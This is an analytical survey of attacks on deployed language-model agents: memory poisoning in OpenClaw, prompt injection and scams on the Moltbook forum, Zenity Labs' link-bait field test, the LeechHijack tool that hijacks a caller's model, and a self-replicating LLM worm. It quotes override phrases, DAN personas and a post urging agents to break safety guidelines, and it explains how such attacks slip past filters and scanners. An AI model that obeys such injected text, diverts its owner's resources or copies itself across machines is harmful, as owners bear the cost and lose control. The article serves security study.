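# Parasitic and adversarial strategies among deployed language-model agents, and the poisoning of agent memory

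## Agents, hosts and memory

An AI *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools. The model reads a request and writes a call for an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. The program performs the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at what it has done.

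The *owner* is the person or organisation that set the agent up and has the authority to instruct it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, call anyone else who deals with the agent a non-owner, and they warn against taking a displayed name as proof of authority. The warning matters because agents now post on forums, install packages from shared stores, sit in chat servers with strangers and query databases that other agents fill. A *platform* is any such service that several agents read from and write to. Once one agent's output becomes another's input, a person who can post to a forum has some influence over every agent that reads it, and through those agents over the machines, accounts and people behind them.

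### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of text and continues it, and everything it works with has to pass through that sequence. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents on one's own machine, begins the sequence with a prompt assembled from a list of tools, a list of skills (installable packages that add abilities), the time, some details of the machine and the contents of several files. The conversation follows, and then whatever the tools return, such as the body of an email, a web page or a page of forum posts.

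Chat formats label which text came from the developer, the user or a tool. Developers train models to give these labels weight, but the models sometimes fail to do so. Nothing in a model's input separates instructions from quotations as strictly as an ordinary database separates commands from data. Database software is built to keep the two apart, so it can store a customer's name that spells out a command without running it.

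*Prompt injection* exploits this. It is text that a model takes as an instruction although it comes from someone without the authority to give one. The injection is indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads while working. A *self-propagating prompt* is an injected instruction that also makes the agent pass it on.

The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can access. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, widens the three conditions to authority, exposure and action, so that they also cover an agent that deletes files or corrupts its own instructions. An OpenClaw agent that reads Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, meets all three. Irregular calls the result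 a "Hijacked Deputy", an agent that still has the powers its owner delegated to it but now follows instructions in a stranger's text.

### The workspace of one agent

The settings of an OpenClaw agent are plain text files in a folder, the workspace. AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions, SOUL.md its persona and limits, TOOLS.md notes on its tools, IDENTITY.md its name and USER.md what it should know about its owner. In the version that Shapira and colleagues ran in February 2026, the software put all five into the model's context on every turn. (OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, a later page, has them enter the system prompt on the first turn of a session. For an attacker the difference is small, since either way the text is in front of the model before any work starts.)

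Three further parts make up the memory. MEMORY.md is the long-term file for facts and decisions worth keeping, a daily log holds running notes in one file per date, and a search tool covers both. The agent needs them because the model retains nothing between sessions. OpenClaw's default instructions tell the agent that it is a fresh instance each time and that "continuity lives in these files".

OpenClaw also has a heartbeat, a periodic check-in that starts a turn without any message from the owner. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, it ran every 30 minutes by default, or every hour under some login methods. The standing prompt instructed the agent to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and to "follow it strictly". If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the software suppressed. As Irregular points out, a user who signed an agent up to Moltbook was in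 effect adding an instruction to this checklist to fetch the latest posts and engage. From then on, the agent visited the forum by itself several times a day and read whatever strangers had posted.

The agent could edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. This was by design, since it let an owner change the agent's behaviour by talking to it. OpenClaw's default template listed reviewing and updating MEMORY.md among the things an agent may do without asking.

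OpenClaw has since replaced HEARTBEAT.md with a scheduled job, as its *Heartbeat migration* describes. The job still runs every 30 minutes by default and still has a scratch note that the agent can rewrite. Under the current scheme, described in OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, only humans write AGENTS.md. But according to the same page, any process that can edit the memory files already controls the workspace. The rule is therefore only as effective as the limits on the agent's file tools.

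### Where a fact can live

The word "memory" covers several kinds of store. In *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026) divide them, as psychologists do, into short-term memory (the current conversation), episodic memory (records of past interactions) and semantic memory (settled factual knowledge). These categories are based mostly on how long information lasts. For analyzing an attack, it is more useful to know who can write to a store and who will later read from it.

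A session's context is the shortest-lived kind of memory. It disappears when the session ends, and anyone whose text reaches the session can write to it. *Persistent memory* is text that an agent stores in one session and loads in later ones. It may sit in a file such as MEMORY.md, which loads whether or not it is relevant to the task, or in a searchable store, which returns only records that resemble the query. A store may also serve several agents or users, as a company's knowledge base does, so one person's entry can appear in another person's session. OpenClaw agents mostly keep private memories, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* advises loading MEMORY.md only in the owner's private session and never in a group chat. This protects the owner's secrets from the group but does less to protect the file from the group's messages, because an agent with general file access can still write to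 it from any session.

Text can get into an agent's memory through an owner's harmless request, such as "Remember that I prefer TypeScript" (a programming language), the sample in the later edition of OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. The sentence enters the session's context, the model calls its file-writing tool, and the tool adds a line to a file. Preferences now go into USER.md; in the earlier edition of the *Memory overview*, they went into MEMORY.md.

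If the owner had only mentioned TypeScript in passing, the fact would have taken more steps to reach MEMORY.md. The agent might first write it in the day's log. If it doesn't, it has another chance when the conversation grows too long for the model. Before the software replaces the older part with a summary, it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. A background pass, which OpenClaw's developers call dreaming, can later promote a note from the log to MEMORY.md, based partly on how often searches have returned it. These steps make up the *write path*.

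The *read path* begins when the owner asks for a script the following week. The long-term files load into the context, including the line about TypeScript, and the agent writes the script in TypeScript. If the preference is only in an old log, the agent has to search for it. OpenClaw's *Memory search* explains that the software has already cut the notes into small chunks and turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The software ranks the chunks separately by closeness in meaning to the query and by matching keywords, merges the two rankings by weight and returns the top results. An optional setting halves a note's score every 30 days, but MEMORY.md is exempt.

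Nothing on this route checks that the owner really prefers TypeScript. A line in a text file also doesn't show where it came from unless something adds a label. The *provenance* of a message or memory is a record of where it came from and who vouched for it. OpenClaw's newer versions keep provenance labels in database columns that the model cannot write to. Without these labels, a sentence the agent copied from a web page looks the same a week later as one its owner typed.

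### Memory poisoning and its neighbours

*Memory poisoning* means getting false or hostile content into persistent memory so that it steers later behaviour. Torra and Bras-Amorós define it more narrowly, as a deliberate modification by another malicious agent with intent to harm. But the attacker can also be a human, as in several of the best-studied attacks.

Memory poisoning differs from prompt injection in that its effect outlasts the session. An injected instruction that makes an agent send one bad email and leaves no trace in any file is prompt injection alone. The two often occur together, when an injected instruction gets saved to the agent's memory. In the clearest instance, which Irregular describes, an agent reads a malicious Moltbook post and copies its instruction into HEARTBEAT.md, and the software then presents the stranger's instruction as the owner's standing order at every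 check-in. The habit of keeping the checklist short makes this worse, because a terse item has no room for caveats that might have weakened the instruction.

Training-data poisoning works on the model itself. There the attacker plants material in the data from which a developer trains a model, and the training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Every agent running on that model inherits the fault, and removing it may take further training. A poisoned memory leaves the weights alone. It affects the agents that read the store, and deleting the record ends it, provided that someone can find the record and that no copies have got into other files. (Torra and Bras-Amorós blur this line a little, since they allow that a model's parameters can count as semantic memory. Keeping the two apart is more useful, because the repairs are so different.)

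Torra and Bras-Amorós also restate a formal model of the attack that Chen and colleagues presented in 2024. The attacker adds records $A(x_t)$ to a clean store, and a trigger phrase $x_t$ will later call them up:

$$D_{\text{poison}}(x_t) = D_{\text{clean}} \cup A(x_t)$$

Let $q$ be a user's query drawn from the usual run of queries $\pi_q$, let $q \oplus x_t$ be the same query with the trigger in it, and let $E(q, D)$ be what the search returns from the store $D$. The attacker wants both of these to be high:

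$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_q}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(\text{LLM}(q \oplus x_t,\; E(q \oplus x_t, D_{\text{poison}}(x_t))) = a_m\big)\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_q}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(\text{LLM}(q,\; E(q, D_{\text{poison}}(x_t))) = a_b\big)\big]$$

The upper expression is the share of triggered queries that end in the harmful action $a_m$. The lower one is the share of ordinary queries that still end in the proper action $a_b$; a high share keeps the owner from noticing. The model fits a searchable store well but MEMORY.md less well, because a file that loads in every session needs no trigger. The model also assumes that the attacker knows what the clean store contains. Torra and Bras-Amorós point out this assumption, and an outsider often will not know the contents.

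To succeed, a poisoned record must be stored in the agent's memory and then influence what the agent does. Researchers measure these steps separately. The *injection success rate* is the share of attempts in which the hostile record is stored. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the agent then does what the attacker wanted. Either rate can be high while the other is low, and the exact definitions vary between studies.

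### Parasites and adversaries

A *host* is any machine, account, platform, other agent or human user that an exploiter draws on to keep operating. A *parasitic strategy* takes a continuing benefit from a host, leaves the host worse off, and depends on the host continuing to work. An *adversarial strategy* aims to make another party act against its own or its owner's interest, whether or not the exploiter depends on that party afterwards. Applying these terms requires knowing who benefits, who is left worse off, and what would happen to the exploiter if the host stopped working.

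A spammer who uses an agent to post advertisements on a forum for agents is parasitic, because the spammer gains attention at others' expense and loses the income if the forum closes or its readers leave. The forum pays for storage and moderation. The owners of the reading agents also pay, since model providers charge by the amount of text a model processes (by OpenClaw's estimate, a single heartbeat that carries the full conversation history uses around 100,000 tokens, or word fragments). The spammer is also adversarial if the posts contain instructions meant to make the reading agents buy or promote something against their owners' wishes.

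A thief who tricks an agent once into sending over its owner's passwords is adversarial but not parasitic. The theft harms the owner, but the thief would lose nothing if the agent's machine were destroyed an hour later. A thief who keeps the access and reads the owner's mail every week, however, needs the host to keep working.

A skill that does its advertised job but also runs computations for its author is clearly parasitic, because the author benefits only while the machine runs and the owner leaves the skill installed. It is also adversarial if the author hid the second function, since the owner then installed it on a false description. Many real cases belong to both categories. It is still useful to establish whether an exploiter depends on its host, because dependence gives it a reason to limit the damage, a trade-off familiar from the biology of disease.

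Some costly behaviour is a malfunction rather than a parasitic or adversarial strategy. For example, when two agents answer each other in an endless loop, their owners pay for it and nobody gains.

### Who is behind an exploit

Agents in three different situations could post an identical message on a forum asking other agents for their access keys. A person may have told the agent to post it, in which case the agent is an instrument and the exploit is that person's. Someone else may have hijacked the agent through a post it read or a note in its memory, in which case its owner is a victim along with the agents it asks. Or the agent may have sought the keys without being told to, because they would have helped with a legitimate task.

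The remedies differ, however. Banning the account deals with a person using an agent, though that person can open another account. A hijacked agent needs its inputs filtered and its memory cleaned. If an agent turns to exploitation in pursuit of its own task, there is no outside attacker to find, and the remedy is to change the model's training, the task or the agent's permissions. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the owner's instructions, the model's full input and the history of the memory files, but observers of a public platform usually have only the post.

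Evidence about agents in early 2026 gives some reason to suspect a person first. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, humans initiated most of the agents' actions and supplied most of the high-level direction. The agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue goals by themselves, even when told to act autonomously, though the scheduling software was faulty for part of the trial. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, so the finding is weak evidence about stronger models on longer tasks.

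Persistent memory makes a hijacking easy to mistake for an agent's own initiative. If a hostile line entered MEMORY.md in March and the agent acts on it in May, the record of the May session may contain no outside text, only the agent's notes and its owner's request, so anyone reading it would conclude that the agent came up with the action itself.

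## Moltbook, where agents read posts written to exploit them

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site that works much like Reddit, on 28 January 2026. Agents post on topic boards called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. People can read everything, but the site allows only agents to post.

An owner enrols an agent by pointing it to a file of instructions. According to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, the agent then registers through the site's API, an interface that lets programs send commands. The agent receives an access key and a link, which the owner uses to claim the account with a confirmed email address and a post on X. Moltbook may also give the agent a reverse captcha, a test meant to admit programs and block people. The test does little to keep people out, since anyone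 can write a program that passes it and then posts whatever they like.

The instructions also tell the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by a security company that examined these files, lists what the agent fetches at each check-in: the 15 newest posts from the boards and accounts it follows, the newest posts from the whole site and the ten posts at the top of the "hot" ranking. (Moltbook's heartbeat file also suggests looking at the feed "every few hours", which may be why some researchers give a longer interval than the default 30 minutes.)

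Because these posts enter the same context as the owner's instructions, an attacker needs only an account and a post that is among the newest when the agent checks Moltbook.

Moltbook was insecure at first. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Wiz had found the site's database open to the public, with 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages. Anyone who took a token could post as the agent it belonged to. Wiz also found that only 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every token.

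Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta said on 10 March it had agreed to buy Moltbook. According to The Decoder, Meta said it was interested in a registry that ties verified agents to human owners. When Exame checked on 1 October, only 214,000 of the site's 2.92 million registered agents had a verified owner. Registered agents aren't necessarily active, either. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents.

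The site is still running, but ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September. In the early weeks, the top ten wrote 6%. Most of the research on attacks covers only those early weeks.

### How many posts were attacks

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a public archive of Moltbook's first nine days, which held 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents. A detector that compared each text with patterns for seven types of attack flagged 15,915 instances. The paper puts this at about 4% of all content, though its totals give 3.3%. Of these instances, 61.5% were "API injection", 31.9% social engineering and 3.7% prompt injection. Social engineering means manipulating a target into cooperating, for example by flattering it or appealing to its interests.

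Any text that matches a pattern therefore counts as an attack here. The patterns may flag a post that quotes an attack to warn about it, and may miss an attack in new wording. API injection makes up most of the total, but Zhang and colleagues neither define it nor give an example. Their example of prompt injection is a post that described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and supplied code to exploit it, which is an attack on the site rather than a hidden instruction to agents reading the post.

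A second scan in the same study searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, while the detector's 3.7% comes to about 590. Because the two sets of patterns gave such different counts, the ratio of social engineering to prompt injection could easily change with a different word list. Zhang and colleagues conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but they measured how often each occurred and how many votes and comments it drew, not how often it made an agent do something.

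They also report that attack posts got six times the engagement of normal posts, with a mean score of 309.3 against 51.3. The gap in comments was smaller, at 8.0 against 3.8. The mean score for attack posts depends heavily on four posts, which total about 2.8 million. Even if all 15,915 flagged items were posts, those four would account for more than half of the total score, and the mean without them would be about 136. If a third of the flagged items were comments, attack posts would have no advantage once those four were excluded.

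Automated voting seems a more likely explanation for the scores of these four posts than popularity among agents. The highest score, 730,718, is 27 times the number of agents in the archive, and a program could exploit the site's voting flaw. Three of the four posts came from accounts that each wrote over 19,000 comments in nine days.

10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, classified 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days using a language model, which can consider context that a word list can't. The model labelled 18.28% of the posts harmful, but most of these were rhetoric. Of all posts, 12.88% were "manipulative", a label that included fear appeals and love-bombing, and 3.7% were toxic. Only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were malicious, a category that included scams, credential theft and harmful commands. Security experts reviewed about 400 sampled posts and disagreed with the model most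 often over the manipulative ones, a category that 10a Labs warns may be too broad. The 1.48% figure is more reliable because a cybersecurity expert also reviewed the posts flagged as malicious.

A few accounts produced much of this material. On 31 January, two accounts, probably run by one operator, posted 7,179 spam messages, 4,999 of them in one minute. If the classifier marked all of these messages as harmful, the two accounts wrote about a sixth of the harmful posts on the site. The largest cluster of malicious posts, a scam that offered automated trading signals, also came from two accounts.

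*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a student project at the National College of Ireland, shows how much one account can distort a sample. Keyword matching found 4,209 injections in a first collection of 47,735 posts and comments, and one account wrote 27% of them. In an extended collection of 137,014 items, that account's share was 3.1%. Keane reports that the injection rate fell from 18.85% to 10.07% between the two collections and attributes the high first figure to that account. But 4,209 out of 47,735 is 8.8%, so the rate did not fall. The 3.1% is also doubtful. If the extended collection includes the first, as Keane's description suggests, the account's 1,137 injections should still make up about 8% of the injections in the extended collection.

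Zhang and colleagues' detector classified about 0.1% of content as prompt injection, Keane's classified 10%, and the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway counted 2.6%. The estimates differ mostly because the studies define injection differently. Keane, for instance, includes embedded advertising and any text that tells a model to take on a new identity. The studies agree more closely on how concentrated the activity was, which matters more to a defender because blocking a few operators would remove a good part of it.

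### What the posts asked for

10a Labs describes an account that asked other agents for their API keys, remarking that its own human shared keys all the time. An API key identifies a paying customer to a service, so whoever holds it can run up charges on the owner's account. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports API keys, passwords and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets in a crawl of Moltbook's first twelve days. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents. Neither study shows that requests like the one above led agents to post these secrets. An agent can leak a key unprompted, by pasting its settings into a post about a technical problem.

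Zhang and colleagues found that 136 accounts had posted the same line of code a total of 2,411 times. Each copy was a request to create units of a cryptocurrency token named CLAW. The scheme was parasitic because it used the forum as free infrastructure and drew attention away from other users. It worked even if no reader obeyed the posts. At the time of Zenity Labs' research, cryptocurrency spam filled the general board so quickly that an ordinary post stayed among the 15 newest for less than a minute.

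One of the two spam campaigns of 31 January farmed engagement with 1,884 posts that opened with a cheerful greeting, followed by commands to upvote and follow, disguised as a system message. An agent that obeyed would have spent its owner's money raising a stranger's reputation. Each owner loses very little, but a high score also means that more readers see the spam account's next post.

Keane classifies 65.2% of the injections as *persona replacement*. Many use the name DAN, short for "do anything now", an unrestricted character that people had long asked chatbots to play. A more literary example is "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", one of the four posts with enormous scores, which urged agents to question and break their safety guidelines. Zhang and colleagues class it as social engineering. Its author had no obvious gain beyond the score, but an agent that accepted such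 a role might be easier for someone else to exploit.

*Harmful help.* A post in 10a Labs' collection offered all agents free access to Claude Opus 4.5, then an expensive model, if they sent their requests through the poster's server. The server could read everything an agent sent to the model, including files and private messages, and could alter the answers that came back. This has the features of a parasitic strategy, because the agent keeps working, perhaps more cheaply than before, and the server's operator benefits for as long as it does. Because it alters the agent's configuration, the change also lasts beyond the session in which the agent read the post. Other posts offered skills, which also persist once an agent installs them.

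Some attackers combined several of these techniques. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that lured agents with a story of abuse and revenge, in which an agent claimed to be giving away its owner's wallet key. Agents that went on to the account's other posts found instructions to build a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some commenters recognised the attack and warned other agents. Zenity Labs did not establish whether any money moved.

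### Zenity Labs' field test

Zenity Labs tested whether agents act on hostile posts, which counts of those posts can't show. It tried to get agents across the site to open a link. The linked page recorded the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and did nothing else.

The researchers first tried a post written by hand in the style of a prompt injection, which got five upvotes and a few visits. When they posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account, because it blocks duplicates. A reworded version got no response. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new wording was worse or whether fewer agents had checked in during the few minutes before other posts buried it.

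So the researchers ran a laboratory experiment. They saved copies of the site's list of newest posts, replaced one post in each copy with a text of their own, and had test agents fetch the list from their server instead of from Moltbook. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models. For each text, they recorded whether the agents ignored it, upvoted it, commented on it or followed its link.

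The agents mostly ignored plain prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that pushed for engagement. Posts in languages other than English also did worse. Stories did well, such as one reporting the findings of a supposed audit of an agent network. So did posts that ended with an open question or discussed heartbeats, skills and configuration. Zenity Labs suggests that these technical terms worked because an agent's own context already contains them.

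Another reason is probably that developers train models to distrust commands inside web pages, so a model is more likely to distrust a crude command than a story with a link, which contains no command. The owner has asked the agent to take part in the forum, which includes looking at what other members have found, so the agent can open the link while still doing its job as it understands it. A filter for suspicious commands would also find nothing to match in the story.

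Zenity Labs set up several accounts for the live campaign because each could post only once every two hours, or every 30 minutes after its first day. Automated jobs wrote varied posts about a network for coordinating agents and embedded the link in them. The accounts also upvoted each other's posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity Labs' own accounts, and 19 comments from others.

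In under a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries, including 468 addresses in the United States. Zenity Labs counts each address as an agent, which is only approximate. One agent may use several addresses, several agents may share one, and a person or an ordinary web crawler could also have opened the public link. The attack's success rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many agents saw the posts.

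It does show that an attacker with a handful of new accounts, using only the site's normal functions, could get software on perhaps a thousand machines to contact a server the attacker chose. Agents that open a link may well refuse a larger request, such as installing a program or sending money. But getting them to open it would be a useful first step, because they then read a page that the attacker controls completely and that isn't subject to Moltbook's rules on post length, duplicates and posting rate.

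### Who wrote the posts

Many people concluded within days that Moltbook was a performance. Sharma's *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'* reports that *MIT Technology Review* found a person had written one of the most widely shared posts, about agents wanting private spaces away from human observers. People could post as agents by using a stolen token while the database was open, sending posts to the API from their own program, or telling their agent word for word what to post.

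Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent does so at odd times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group and 54.8% in the human-influenced group. Li also traced six viral phenomena, such as the agents' invented religion, to the accounts that began them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

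The measure can misclassify accounts in both directions. A heartbeat only gives an agent the chance to post. If an agent takes that chance with probability $p$ at each check-in, independently of the last, its coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{1-p}$, which is below 0.5 only when $p$ exceeds three quarters. An agent left alone that has a one-half probability of posting at each check-in therefore scores 0.71 and lands in the middle group, while a person's spam script on a timer counts as autonomous. This makes the 15.3% a poor estimate of how many agents acted by themselves. The 54.8% is harder to dismiss because this simple model cannot produce scores above 1.0, although an outage or a changed schedule could also produce them.

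Li's best evidence comes from the 44-hour shutdown. Because the site had reset all keys, an agent could return only after its owner logged it in again. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. (Li doesn't reconcile this second figure with the 54.8%.) This shows that the irregular accounts had attentive owners, as Li's theory predicts, but those owners need not have written the posts. Neither the wording nor the owners' profiles were significantly associated with timing, so they gave no support either way.

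Zhang and colleagues found that agents posted most during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were triggering the posts. Li found that four accounts, which commented within fractions of a second of each other, had written 32% of all comments before Moltbook intervened.

The objection defeats the claim that agents spontaneously developed a religion or turned on humanity, but it does much less to weaken the security findings. 10a Labs argues that a malicious post is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. Zenity Labs' test supports this, since people planned that campaign entirely and it still drew agents. The attack does need real agents among the readers. If most accounts were puppets, it would have fewer victims than the membership figures suggest, and Zenity Labs did conclude that hundreds of agents were active around its posts, not tens of thousands.

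The authorship dispute matters far more to whether agents devised any of these exploits themselves. It's impossible to tell from the posts alone, but where there are hints, they suggest that people did. The security company Permiso found that someone had instructed some of the agents to attack others with prompt injection, SecurityWeek reports. Exame found 651 comments in which the agent had apparently published its instructions or draft by mistake, some beginning with a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. The warnings that agents posted under attacks are no better evidence that they acted independently, because an owner can ask for those too.

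No study of Moltbook documents an exploit that an agent demonstrably invented, but this is weak evidence that no agent invented one, since data of this kind could hardly reveal it. The closest example of a strategy that no one planned arose from Zenity Labs' campaign, when other accounts began to publish variations of its posts. Zenity Labs believes that agents made these copies by themselves. If so, they were spreading bait that they had presumably mistaken for an interesting post.

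## Programs and personas that live off a host

Several of the schemes on Moltbook targeted API keys, but an attacker can use a stranger's paid model without taking the key. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does its advertised job and also makes the agent that calls it work for the tool's author.

### A tool that uses its caller's model

The tool connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic developed so that one tool can serve many agents. Third parties have published thousands of MCP tools, often with little vetting.

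The attacker first publishes a working tool, such as a calculator, that contains a dormant extra function. A trigger, such as a certain number of uses, later activates this function. The tool still does the calculation, but it withholds the result and instead returns a task fetched from the attacker's server. The agent treats the task as one more step in its owner's work, solves it and calls the tool again with the answer. The tool sends the answer to the attacker and returns the withheld result, and the agent continues its owner's work.

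This works because the agent treats whatever a tool returns as part of its assigned task. Permission checks don't catch it because the owner allowed the tool to return text and use the network. It is an indirect prompt injection by the usual definition, but an unusual one, since the injected text may be as innocuous as an exam question.

*MalTool* (2026) describes less subtle malicious tools that seize the machine's processor or graphics chip directly and slow the agent down. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) defines a broader category, agent resource hijacking, which also includes cases where an agent refuses to reveal an access key but uses it to carry out a stranger's request.

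Zhang and colleagues tested LeechHijack on three agent frameworks, OpenManus, Pydantic-AI and OWL. Some agents ran entirely on a local machine, some entirely in the cloud, and some used tools on remote servers. The models were DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. While the agents worked on research problems and graduate-level science questions, the tool gave them questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

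The reported success rate of 77.25% is the mean of six results, all with DeepSeek. When Zhang and colleagues compared all four models in OpenManus, the rates were 75.6% for GPT-4o, 67.9% for DeepSeek, 65.0% for Qwen and 43.6% for Gemini, which average 63%. These figures appear to count correct answers rather than successful hijackings. DeepSeek answers 87.1% of MMLU questions correctly when asked directly, so an attack that worked every time would score only about 87%. The reported rates therefore probably understate how often the agents did the attacker's work.

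A hidden task generally used more than 6,000 of the owner's tokens, on average 18.62% of what a normal request used. Most went into reading the conversation so far, which the agent sends to the model again at every step. Only a fraction went into the answer, so the owner lost much more than the attacker gained.

An owner is unlikely to notice this in a single task. The average delay was about three seconds, or 3.33%. Token use varies a lot even without an attack, because an agent may take different steps each time. In OpenManus, average token use under attack ranged from 10% below normal to 51% above it, depending on the model and the benchmark.

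The theft would become easier to detect over a longer period, despite the variation. If token use varies about as much as the DeepSeek agents' running times did, with a standard deviation close to the mean, an 18.62% rise would stand out after roughly 230 tasks with the tool and 230 without it. An attacker could delay discovery by triggering the hidden function less often, but would get less free work.

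Two security scanners also missed the attack. One raised a single false alarm about the wording of the calculator's description, and the other reported the same 13 findings for the clean and altered tools. A language model that read the full record afterwards caught 69% to 96% of the attacks on OpenManus agents, but only about 39% of those on OWL agents, whose records are more complicated.

The disguise also depends on the owner still getting good answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't compromise the agent's main task, and for most setups the changes in accuracy look like noise. With Pydantic-AI, however, accuracy fell in six of seven categories, by an average of 12 percentage points. An owner might attribute the drop to the model, or replace the tool.

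LeechHijack is parasitic in the strict sense, but it doesn't copy itself, so it reaches new hosts only when other owners install it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could leave the tool harmless until it became popular and then activate the hijacking remotely. They ran all their experiments in sandboxes on their own agents, so the results don't show whether any published tool does this.

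### A worm that runs on its victims' machines

A computer worm spreads without waiting for anyone to install it. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching those flaws stops them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one in which a language model works out a different attack for each machine. (Worms made only of text, by contrast, spread through other people's agents and don't need to break into a machine.)

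The worm's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so no provider can cut off the worm's access. When the worm takes over a machine with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), it installs a copy of the model there. On weaker machines it installs only the agent program, which sends its queries to the GPU machines. Copies of the worm share the passwords they find and avoid attacking the same target at the same time.

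Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines made up of Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated smart devices. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. (The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The share of the 33 machines is 70%.) The longest chains of infection ran to seven generations.

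Only 44% of the worm's attempts to gain administrator access succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. Other copies of the worm made up for this by trying the same machine again. Once the worm had access, it copied itself successfully 88% of the time, using tools the researchers had written because the model made too many mistakes when installing the worm without them.

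The network was an easy target because every machine had at least one planted vulnerability and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would hide the worm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small model can adapt its attacks to different machines, but it does not show that the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-kept network or survive once someone was looking for it.

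Guan and colleagues claim that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims' machines do the computing. The attacker pays to build and launch the worm, and the victims pay for the electricity and lose the use of their GPUs. Older worms also spread at almost no extra cost, as the paper acknowledges. Unlike them, this worm tailors its attack to each target, which used to take a skilled person hours.

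In the main experiment, every copy of the worm used a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs, even after taking over a GPU machine, so that the researchers could run several networks at once. They tested the theft of computing power separately, and the worm installed both the model and itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Spreading and stealing computing power each worked, but no run showed the worm spreading for a week on stolen computing power alone.

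The worm's model also needs a GPU with about 80 GB of memory, which few office computers have, but this limit may not protect them for long. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models small enough to run on consumer hardware could already break into simple targets and copy themselves there.

Even when computing is free, each new infection carries a risk for the attacker, because someone may notice the worm, report it and give defenders a sample to study.

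### How much a parasite can take

Biological parasites face a similar problem. Suppose an infected host passes a parasite on to $b$ others per week and remains infectious for $T$ weeks. While uninfected hosts are plentiful, it infects

$$R = bT$$

others in total. A parasite that takes more from its host can make more copies of itself, which raises $b$. But it may also kill the host or drive it into isolation sooner, which lowers $T$. The parasite that spreads best is the one with the highest product, and it may be quite mild.

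In *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies parasitology to AI, Douglas argues that the level of harm that best serves a parasite depends on how it spreads. A parasite that spreads through close contact needs its host to stay active, so selection favours less harm, and the relationship may even come to benefit both. One that survives outside its host, for example in soil or water, can do more harm, because the host only has to shed it before dying. If an intermediary such as a mosquito carries the parasite, the intermediary must stay healthy enough to travel, but the final host's health matters less.

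LeechHijack seems to fit, since it depends on a long relationship with its host and does little harm, but its mildness comes from design rather than selection. Its developers chose the size and frequency of the hidden tasks to keep token use within the normal range. Because the tool doesn't copy itself, the trade-off affects the total it takes, which is the weekly amount multiplied by the number of weeks before the owner removes it. A better test would be to follow tools in a public store and see whether those that take more from their hosts disappear sooner than those that take less.

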